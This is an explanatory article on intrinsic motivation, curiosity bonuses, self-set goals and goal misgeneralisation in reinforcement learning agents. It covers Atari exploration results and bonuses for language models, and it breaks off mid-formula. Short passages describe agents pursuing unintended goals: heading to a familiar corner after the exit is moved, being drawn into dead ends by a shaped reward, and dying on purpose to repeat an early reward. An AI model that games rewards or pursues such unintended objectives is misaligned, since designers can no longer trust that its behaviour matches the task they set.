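# Intrinsic motivation, self-chosen goals and goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning agents

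## Reward, goals and exploration in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers usually tie the reward to a task they want done, such as winning at backgammon. Since around 1990, researchers have also built agents that receive reward for things unconnected to any particular task, such as entering unfamiliar situations or getting better at predicting the results of their actions. They call these agents intrinsically motivated, a term from psychology. Some of these agents also set their own goals and learn to reach them.

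A separate body of work studies goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent can keep its skill in a new situation but apply it to something its designer never intended. Whether curiosity or self-chosen goals make this more likely, less likely or different in kind is an open question. It is easy to confuse the issue because "intrinsic" and especially "goal" have several meanings in this literature. A small maze is enough to distinguish these meanings.

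### A maze with one reward

The maze is on a six-by-six grid. The agent starts in the south-west corner, the exit is in the north-east corner, and the only route between them takes ten moves. The agent cannot turn back, and at each of the ten moves it can either follow the route or enter a dead end, which ends the attempt.

At every step the agent observes its state (here, the square it stands on) and picks an action. The rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes is its policy. After each action the agent receives a reward, and the reward function is the rule that fixes the amount: in this maze 1 for stepping onto the exit and 0 for anything else. The agent's task is to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come. In most work later rewards count for less, and Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned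 Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form of this discounted return, which amounts to

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ the reward for the move after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, an agent that makes no mistakes collects its single reward on the tenth move, and its return from the start is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

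A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. For the faultless agent, the value is 0.39 at the start, 0.66 with five moves to go and 1 with one move to go. For an agent that tosses a coin at every fork, it is less than 0.0004 at the start and 0.5 at the last fork. Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that many learning methods rely on such predictions, which let the agent treat an action as good if it raises the predicted return, long before any reward arrives.

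However, the agent needs some reward to base its predictions on, and that is hard to get when rewards are rare. The coin-tossing agent reaches the exit once in 1,024 attempts on average, and it has about a 38% chance of making a thousand attempts without reaching it. Ten more forks would cut the odds on each attempt to about one in a million. Until the agent reaches the exit, every attempt returns zero, so it can't tell a move along the route from a move into a dead end. Exploration, meaning trying actions whose results are still unknown, is easy when rewards are frequent enough to guide it, but with sparse rewards the agent must explore before it has any evidence about where to look.

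Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built a richer example. Their simulated playroom contains a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings, but the agent can tell the blocks apart only while the light is on. So it switches the light on, finds and presses the blue block to start the music, switches the light off again and kicks the ball into the bell, a sequence of fourteen actions by their count. With only six options at each step, there are about 78 billion sequences of that length. More than one may work, but an agent acting at random would still take a very long time to make the monkey cry out.

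The designer could also reward the agent along the way. This takes what Chentanez and colleagues call "considerable ingenuity", and it can backfire. Suppose the designer of the maze adds a small reward for each move that reduces the agent's straight-line distance to the exit. Some dead ends are closer to the exit than the forks that lead to them, so the agent gets the reward for entering them. This is an example of reward misspecification, in which the reward function itself rewards behaviour that the designer does not want.

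### Intrinsic motivation in psychology and in machines

Psychologists developed the idea of intrinsic motivation to explain animal behaviour that the leading theory could not. Clark Hull argued in the 1940s that all behaviour stems from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association. But in 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues found that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at a mechanical puzzle, and learn to unlatch it, without being offered food or water. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space before eating. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes a plainer case from 1955, in which animals learned to produce a response when the only reward was the sudden onset of a light.

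Most psychologists rejected one possible defence of Hull, that exploring appeals to animals because it has led to food in the past. Barto explains why. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the association. A learned appeal also fades unless the animal keeps getting the original reward, whereas the appeal of exploring does not. Daniel Berlyne, who did the most to work out what attracts an exploring animal, pointed to novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, and thought that moderate amounts attract more than extreme ones.

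Computer scientists most often borrow a later definition from *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000), which calls an activity intrinsically motivated when a person does it "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A student who does homework out of interest, rather than for a parent's approval, meets this definition. To measure intrinsic motivation, experimenters tell people that the work is over, leave them alone with the task and some distractions, and record how long they go back to the task.

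In reinforcement learning the term refers to a number. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, gave his agent a world model, that is, a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. The agent's reward at each step was a sum:

r = r_ext + r_int

Here r_ext is the reward the designer attaches to a task, and r_int in Schmidhuber's system was the change in how reliable the world model's predictions appeared to be. He wrote of a "curiosity goal" at the time, and used the term "intrinsic reward" when he looked back on this line of work (Schmidhuber, 2010). Chentanez and colleagues kept the sum but changed r_int, so that their agent earned extra reward when it failed to predict a change in a light or sound.

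An extrinsic reward is given for the task the designer wants done, while the system computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own experience, whether or not the agent succeeds at any task. An intrinsic reward for novelty, prediction error, information gain or learning progress (the rate at which predictions or success at a goal are changing) is called a curiosity reward. In the maze, the designer might add a reward of 0.1 for entering a square for the first time, with smaller amounts for later visits. Even a failed attempt then earns some reward, and the agent can start using its record to distinguish between moves well before it finds the exit.

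The term "intrinsic motivation", borrowed from psychology, fits these agents only loosely. Ryan and Deci's interested student gets no reward apart from the activity itself, whereas the curious agent explores because it receives a separate reward for exploring. The learning process works the same way whether the reward comes from curiosity or from an external task. Schmidhuber and Barto both regard this as an advantage, since curiosity then needs no separate learning mechanism, but it also means that "for its own sake" describes the designer's intention better than anything in the algorithm.

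Findings about people do not automatically apply to reinforcement learning agents either. Ryan and Deci report a meta-analysis in which almost every kind of tangible reward that people expected for performing a task reduced their intrinsic motivation for it. In the sum above, increasing r_ext does not change r_int. The exit may draw the agent away from unvisited squares, but the intrinsic reward for visiting them stays the same.

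"Intrinsic" does not mean "inside the agent". Barto points out that an animal's nervous system produces all of its reward signals, including the one that follows a pat on the head. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) uses hunger as an example of extrinsic motivation, because although its source is internal, an animal that looks for food because of it is after a separate outcome. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives a more useful test, which is whether the reward depends on the agent's past. An extrinsic reward does not, because it comes from a fixed function of the environment. Reaching the exit of a maze, for example, earns a reward of 1 on the first visit and on the thousandth. A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, so the same move can be worth making at first but not later.

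Even this test does not settle every case. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) called the computational difference between the two kinds of motivation "a murky and controversial subject". They searched through many reward functions and scored each one by how well agents trained on it did on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness across several environments. Barto concludes from this work that the difference is one of degree. Eating affects survival directly, while play affects it through a long and uncertain chain of causes, and there is no sharp line between them. A designer who writes the two terms of the sum separately can still distinguish them in the code.

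### Four things called a goal

Ask what the agent's goal is in the maze and there are four defensible answers.

In the maze, the reward function rewards reaching the exit. This matches the intended objective, the goal that the designer means the agent to pursue. But the reward function is part of the training set-up, and as Colas and colleagues note, the agent receives rewards for the moves it makes without having access to the function itself. Knowing the function is therefore not enough to predict what the trained agent will do in places where it never collected a reward.

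A policy can also take a goal as an input. A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of a goal alongside the current state, so the same policy heads for the exit when given the exit as its goal and turns into the dead end at column 2, row 3 when given that square. Colas and colleagues define this kind of goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards what the description specifies. For a square in the maze, the description is its coordinates, and the function might return 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. In the standard version of the problem, engineers fix the set of goals and supply the functions.

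The agent may also supply the goal input itself. If one part of the agent, the goal selector, draws coordinates from the squares the agent has already reached, the agent is autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "end"), meaning that it generates its own goals and learns to reach them. The policy can stay the same, because only the source of its input has changed. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) adds a mixed case, the teachable agent, whose goal selector other agents can influence through instructions or demonstrations. The goals an agent sets itself may have nothing to do with the designer's task. For example, an autotelic agent could become expert at reaching every dead end in the maze and hardly ever select the exit.

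The remaining sense is the agent's behavioural objective, the goal that its behaviour appears to serve, which an observer has to infer. Suppose the agent now sees a picture of the whole maze with the exit marked, and the designer trains it on many different mazes that all have the exit in the north-east corner. It learns to get there without error. "It goes to the exit" and "it goes to the north-east corner" both describe every training run perfectly. The designer then moves the exit to the dead end at column 2, row 3. If the agent passes the turning and makes no wrong moves on its way to the empty corner, "it goes to the north-east corner" was the better description all along. This is roughly goal misgeneralisation. The reward function was not at fault, since it rewarded only reaching the exit.

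The terms "behavioral goal" and "behavioural objective" are easy to confuse. Sigaud and colleagues follow a convention in which a "behavioral goal" is the goal the policy receives as input, and an "achieved goal" is the one that the resulting behaviour fulfils. An agent's behavioral goal can therefore differ from its behavioural objective.

In a single run, each of these meanings of "goal" can refer to a different place. An autotelic agent in the altered maze might select column 4, row 2 and then walk to the north-east corner, while the reward function gives reward at column 2, row 3. The goal is column 2, row 3 if defined by the reward function, column 4, row 2 if defined by the input the agent set for itself, and the corner if inferred from its behaviour. "The agent chose its own goal" and "the designer trained the agent to find the exit" are both true of this run, but neither statement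 is enough to predict where the agent goes.

### Open-ended learning and long horizons

Researchers often hope that agents which set their own goals will keep learning indefinitely, which they usually call "open-ended" learning. Definitions of the term have tended to combine autonomy, intrinsic motivation, abstraction and many other properties. Sigaud and colleagues reduce it to one elementary property. A process is open-ended for an observer if, after any point in time, it will eventually produce an element that the observer considers new. The elements can be anything, including observations, skills, reward functions and goals. If the elements are goals and the agent learns to pursue them, the result is open-ended goal-conditioned learning.

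An open-ended process therefore produces an unlimited number of distinct elements, since there is always another new one to come. The maze does not meet this condition for an observer who counts squares as goals, because an agent could select its own goals there forever and still have only thirty-six to choose from. Endless learning is not sufficient either, because an agent in a changing world could switch between a few policies forever without producing a new one.

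Whether an agent counts as open-ended under this definition depends heavily on the observer. A program that sets itself the goal of counting to ten, then to eleven, then to twelve, and so on, is open-ended to anyone who accepts each number as new. Sigaud and colleagues see this problem and suggest that a stricter observer could require goals that are substantially or interestingly new, or whole new kinds of goal. Such an observer could reject the counting program, but the definition still leaves much of the judgement to the observer. It also requires an infinite run, which no experiment can provide, so anyone who calls an actual agent open-ended is extrapolating from a finite record.

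"Long-horizon" and "open-ended" are often used together, but they mean different things. A task is long-horizon when many actions lie between a choice and the outcome that determines whether it was a good one. The discount factor limits how far ahead an outcome can be and still affect the choice. If the route through the maze were a hundred moves long, the reward at the exit would be worth about 0.00003 at the start with γ at 0.9, and about 0.37 with γ at 0.99. An agent that solved this longer maze the same way every day would be performing a long-horizon task that was not open-ended. Open-ended behaviour can also have a short horizon, as when an agent keeps finding new things to do for years but each is only three moves away.

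## Curiosity rewards: novelty, surprise and learning progress

Designers usually give the curiosity reward a weight, β, when they add it to the task reward:

r = r_ext + β r_int

With β at 0 the agent gets no intrinsic reward for exploring, and with a very large β the task reward hardly affects what it learns. The right value depends on the scale of r_int, which differs between methods and games and usually shrinks as the agent learns. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) divided r_int by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's intrinsic returns, so that one setting could work across several games.

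Every curiosity reward is meant to measure how much the agent still has to learn about a situation. The methods use different evidence, and randomness alone can produce some of it.

### Counting visits

The simplest evidence is a count of visits. A standard bonus is

r_int = 1/√N

where N is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state. The bonus is 1 after one try, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of observations. For small problems, theorists have proved limits on how far an agent with this bonus can fall short of the best policy.

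Counting works in a maze with thirty-six squares. In a video game the agent sees an image made of thousands of pixels and rarely sees exactly the same one twice, so almost every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which also gives an image some credit for visits to similar images. They used a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images seen so far. The agent asks the model for the probability of the current image (ρ), trains the model on that image once, and asks again (ρ′). If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), with n the total number of images. Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

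N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model gives an image a probability of 2% and training on it once more raises this to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is 2, as if the agent had seen that image in two of 100 images. If the probability rises only to 2.1%, the pseudo-count is almost 20, because a model that hardly changes has little left to learn about the image. Bellemare and colleagues set the bonus, including its weight, to 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new image, about 0.035 for a pseudo-count of 2 and about 0.011 for one of 20.

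This approach requires a suitable density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists two of the requirements. Training on an image must never lower the probability the model assigns to it, and the model must learn more slowly over time. In 2017, Tang and colleagues found a simpler method, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. They converted each state into a short code and counted the codes in a table. States that share a code count as the same, so the choice of code determines which states the agent can treat as new.

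### Prediction error and the noisy TV

The agent can also predict the result of an action with its world model, observe the actual result, and receive the squared error as its reward. Errors are usually large in unfamiliar situations and fall with experience, so this reward leads the agent towards what it has not yet learned. This method does not need a density model.

But prediction errors don't always fall. For example, a room might contain a door and a screen. The screen shows a single pixel that is black (0) or white (1) at random. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The door follows a rule that the agent can learn, so the agent's predictions about it are wrong by 0.5 at first, then by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Learning progress is the drop in error since the previous visit.

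| Visit | Screen: squared error | Door: squared error | Screen: learning progress | Door: learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |

An agent rewarded with the squared error gets the same reward from the screen and the door on the first visit. After that, the screen gives more reward on every visit, for a total of 1.25 over five visits compared with 0.55 for the door. The agent will therefore learn to stay at the screen, even though it has nothing left to learn there. This is the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for learning progress instead gets no reward at the screen, so it goes to the door.

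Burda and colleagues distinguish four causes of high prediction error. The agent may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find the best model available. Only the lack of examples is a reason to explore. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness. A reward based on raw prediction error doesn't distinguish between them. Outcomes that aren't truly random can cause the same problem if they are hard enough to predict. A robot that tries to predict where each key on a bunch will land may fail for so long that it gets stuck on the keys, just as it would on the screen.

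Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that predicts every pixel will always get the leaves wrong, although they have no effect on it. Their remedy was to predict only those features of the scene that have something to do with the agent's actions. One network converts the images before and after an action into two lists of features, φ(s) and φ(s′), and learns to work out from these which action the agent took. A second network predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action. The reward is

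r_int = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the predicted list and η is a scaling factor. Since the leaves give no clue to the action, the features have no reason to include them.

This works less well if the agent has the remote control. Pressing the button changes the picture, so the picture carries information about the action, and features that capture it include the randomness again. The features can also leave out things that matter but that the agent cannot immediately affect. They also change during training, so the same situation can produce a different reward for reasons unrelated to how familiar it is.

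### Separating ignorance from noise

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, removes the randomness from the question. The designer creates a neural network with random weights, called the target network, and never trains it. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). A second network, the predictor, trains on the observations the agent collects and learns to reproduce these numbers. The reward is the predictor's error:

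r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

A neural network makes smaller errors on inputs like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation, even though the target numbers are arbitrary. The same observation always produces the same target, and the designer can make the predictor large enough to match it. In the example above, the predictor soon learns the correct outputs for a black pixel and a white one, and the screen no longer produces a reward.

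A large screen full of static is harder for RND to handle, because it keeps producing images that the predictor has never seen. RND also measures only whether an observation is familiar, so it gives no bonus for learning what an action does in a familiar place. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses another weakness, inconsistent bonuses, by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution for each state. Its mathematical analysis assumes that these distributions are independent between states, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for states that look alike.

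Another option is to train several world models and reward the agent where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r_int = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f̄ is their mean prediction for action a in state s. If the five predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the door, the reward is 0.04. At the screen they all end up predicting 0.5, and the reward is zero even though every prediction is wrong. The cost is five models instead of one. Disagreement about the screen also fades only after the models have seen plenty of it, and five models that make the same mistake produce no reward for correcting it.

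Because this reward does not depend on what happens next, the designer can calculate how to change the policy to increase it, without trial and error. Pathak and colleagues used this method on a real robot arm. After 700 interactions, the arm touched or moved unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error. But the prediction-error arm used ordinary reinforcement learning, so the gap reflects both the different reward and the more efficient training. The method was limited to short horizons.

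Information gain is the most principled of these measures. Here the agent holds a probability distribution over possible models of the world, with parameters θ, and receives as its reward the reduction in uncertainty (entropy, H) that a new observation brings:

r_int = H(θ before) − H(θ after)

If the agent thinks it equally likely that a lever always opens the door and that it never does, one pull reveals which is true and earns 1 bit. If it is already certain that the screen shows fair coin tosses, seeing another toss earns nothing. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that bonuses of this kind fade to zero once the agent is sure enough how the world works.

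No one can maintain an exact distribution over the weights of a large neural network, so practical versions approximate it. VIME, a 2016 method by Houthooft and colleagues, used a network with probabilistic weights, and ensembles like the one above are another approximation. The reward may also fade before the agent has explored enough. Bellemare and colleagues showed that information gain is at most 1/N̂ for their density models, and Kolter and Ng had earlier shown that bonuses that shrink that fast cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

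Learning progress, the last two columns of the table, is among the oldest of these ideas. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent already used a version of it, and Bellemare and colleagues also credit Oudeyer and colleagues (2007). If e_n is the error before a new piece of experience and e_(n+1) the error after it, the reward is

r_int = e_n − e_(n+1)

The formula is simple but hard to apply, because the agent has to know how well its earlier model would have done on the same material, and individual errors vary randomly. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress in image-based problems. Even with better computation, the agent would get no reward now for something it can only learn later, just as it gets none for the screen.

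*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a practical method with two networks. The first predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its error. The second trains on errors recorded before the latest update and estimates what the error would have been before that update. The reward is this estimate minus the current error. Averaging over many past errors reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky frame.

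Using logarithms changes what the agent finds rewarding. For the door, the rewards would be about 0.45, 0.58, 0.81 and 1.39, rising as the agent masters it, while the plain differences fall from 0.09 to 0.03. Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their theorem shows only that, under its assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and one is zero exactly when the other is. The reward could therefore still fall while information gain rises.

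### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player searches rooms full of traps for keys and treasure. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps without a reward. An agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. In 2016 most published agents still had average scores close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, which used pseudo-counts, learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached a steady 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

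Two years later, Burda and colleagues tested RND on this game and five others with rare rewards. They ran 128 copies of each game in parallel, for nearly two billion frames in total. The games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it had just chosen, so it could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

They also had the agent learn separate value functions for the game score and for curiosity, which were then added together. The predicted score included only points earned before "game over", while the predicted curiosity reward continued into the next game. The agent might have become too cautious to try a difficult jump if dying had cut off all future curiosity reward. If the predicted score had also continued into the next game, the agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and repeated this indefinitely.

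For comparison, they trained agents with the same learning algorithm but no bonus, and agents whose bonus was the error in predicting the next observation. The table gives the average final scores.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-observation error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
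| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND beat both the average human and the previous best average of 3,700, without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Agents trained without the game score still found more than half of the rooms. But the bonus made little difference on *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and none of the agents scored above zero on *Pitfall!*.

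The agent rewarded for next-observation error scored 400 points because of the noisy TV problem. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action, so at the boundary the agent could never be sure which room the next step would leave it in. Its prediction error there never went away, so it kept receiving the reward.

RND's lead is only partly due to its bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same, stronger learning agent and tuned each on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The older pseudo-counts matched the newer bonuses and reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames. Each bonus also did better than its inventors had reported. The test used RND's bonus without the accompanying techniques, such as treating the two rewards separately, which Burda and colleagues had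 found important. Much of the progress on this game therefore came from the learning algorithm around the bonus and from the amount of experience.

The agents also remained poor at planning ahead. The first level has six locked doors but only four keys, and each key works once. To finish the level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving two easier doors shut and giving up the immediate reward for opening them. The RND agent did this only rarely, by accident. Burda and colleagues concluded that the method handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long period.

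Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept returning to danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, slipping between laser gates and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus.

### Agents trained on curiosity alone

The same year, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They used the game score only to see what the agents had learned.

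They also hid the end of each game from the agents. In some games, an agent that knows when the game ends can get a high score just by learning to stay alive, which would make curiosity look more useful than it is. Without that information, death only sends the agent back to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start so often that returning to it gave them almost no curiosity reward.

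The study compared four ways of representing the image before predicting it: raw pixels, the features of an untrained random network, the action-related features of Pathak and colleagues, and features from a network that learns to compress images. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Agents with action-related features outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. On *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When two curiosity-driven agents played *Pong* against each other, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

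Beating a random agent is a low bar, and in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty often raises the score because game designers use novelty to guide players. In *Breakout*, for example, each brick the ball destroys adds to the score and leaves a more complicated pattern behind, so an agent looking for unfamiliar patterns also scores points. Seeking novelty may not improve performance in environments that weren't designed to be interesting.

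They then added a noisy TV to one of their environments, a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching it. Without the television, agents with only the task reward never found the goal, whereas agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. With a television on the wall and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta later used a version of the same test, and their disagreement reward did about as well as prediction error without the television and better with it.

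### Exploration methods in 2025 and 2026

No single reward has won. The clearest illustration comes from Hou and colleagues, who ran seven methods on *MountainCar*, a simple control problem with a car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and returned a random observation. Four of the methods show the pattern:

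| Reward | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Adding noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but without noise it did much worse than disagreement and plain prediction error. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was also small compared with the variation between its five runs. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress visited the most places both when a wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when one action produced random images (1,340). In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations in the same episode did slightly better. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hou and colleagues report that their agent began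 scoring within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a much wider comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, which tested 24 intrinsic rewards in one common system. Each agent first explored without a task, and the researchers then measured how well its world model supported tasks it had not practised. Curiosity rewards did best as a group, ahead of rewards for visiting rare states and rewards for competence such as empowerment (how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes). The best individual method varied by environment. In simulated bodies controlled through joint sensors, disagreement was among the best methods, and many methods matched an agent trained directly on the task. In *Craftax*, a game of gathering and crafting, plain prediction error did very well, but even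 the best method reached only 51% of a task-trained agent's performance.

The methods of 2017 to 2019 are still in use, partly as baselines. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, included RND, disagreement and the 2017 prediction-error method among 20 rewards for a simulated fruit fly, although a reward for acquiring distinct skills matched real flies best. The remedies for noise are worth using in noisy environments, but an agent with the simplest reward may explore just as well when there is little noise.

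### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers have also begun using these bonuses to train language models. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and often reward them only at the end, for a correct answer. This brings back the maze problem. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the model has to stumble on a rare, coherent chain of steps before it can start learning from success. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several attempts to address this, including a version of RND and bonuses for answers whose meaning or internal representation is unusual. Another method, CDE, bases its curiosity reward on how improbable the model's text is by its own estimate and how much several value estimates disagree, according to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*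 (2026).

One experiment tested directly whether such a bonus helps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a language model answers questions by searching for paragraphs of text. It receives 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a second version with the familiar sum:

R = R_task + 0.1 × R_explore

R_explore is 1 if no other attempt in the current training batch retrieved the same set of paragraph titles, and 0 otherwise. Training on correct answers alone extended the range of problems the model could solve by more than training with the bonus did. The researchers suggest that the bonus was largely unnecessary because the model already produced 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem before this training. The result is weak evidence against such bonuses in general, since it comes from one setting and a fault on a shared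 computer stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

This bonus also differs from the curiosity of the Atari agents. It compares an attempt with others in the same batch and keeps no record of earlier ones, so the model can earn it repeatedly for the same paragraphs, provided no other attempt in the batch retrieves them. The model can earn it as easily for irrelevant paragraphs as for useful ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a more refined comparison, with the same weight of 0.1. It averages the model's internal activity over each answer and gives a larger bonus to answers that differ from the rest in an unusual direction, but it also compares only answers to the same prompt within a batch. Both bonuses reward variety among current attempts, so neither has to fade as the model gains experience, unlike bonuses based on visit counts or learning progress.

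## When maximising an intrinsic reward fails to produce exploration

Besides curiosity rewards, other intrinsic rewards measure how much control the agent has, how evenly it visits states and how varied its behaviour is. Researchers also use these for exploration, although it is less obvious why maximising them should teach the agent anything.

### Control, coverage and variety

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them another option. Empowerment measures such options in bits. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next few actions, A, and what it observes afterwards, S′:

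empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later observation, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all possible probability distributions of the actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. At a fork in the maze, the agent can reach either of two squares in one move, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In a dead end its empowerment is zero, and a screen of random pixels adds nothing if the agent's actions don't affect it.

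An agent that seeks empowerment therefore avoids dead ends. At the last fork, however, it has no reason to prefer the exit, because the attempt ends there too and leaves it with zero bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will not seek a goal that offers it little influence, and write that empowerment is "not designed to explore the environment". Empowerment helps an agent choose where to be when it already knows how its surroundings work.

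The formula measures what the agent could do, and the random actions in it do not predict what the agent will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes this point about human empowerment. The designer must also decide which observations count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent should control. The reward can also depend on someone else's control. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), an assistant earns reward when a human's actions have more influence over later states, so it does not have to work out what the human wants.

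State-visitation entropy rewards an even spread of visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, define it as

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. An agent that stays in one of four rooms scores 0 bits, and one that divides its time equally between them scores 2 bits. To maximise this score, the method estimates where the agent has been going, sets the highest reward for the states it visits least, trains a new policy on that reward and adds it to a collection. It then repeats the process. At the start of a run the agent picks one policy from the collection at random and follows it throughout. Hazan and colleagues proved that the collection gets as close as they like to the maximum if the planning and the estimates are accurate enough. Unlike a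 count bonus, the entropy score does not have to shrink as the agent gains experience.

The third kind of reward is for skill diversity. In the method of Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), the agent draws a label z, called a skill, at the start of each run and acts on it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the skill from each state the agent visits. The reward is

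r_int = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

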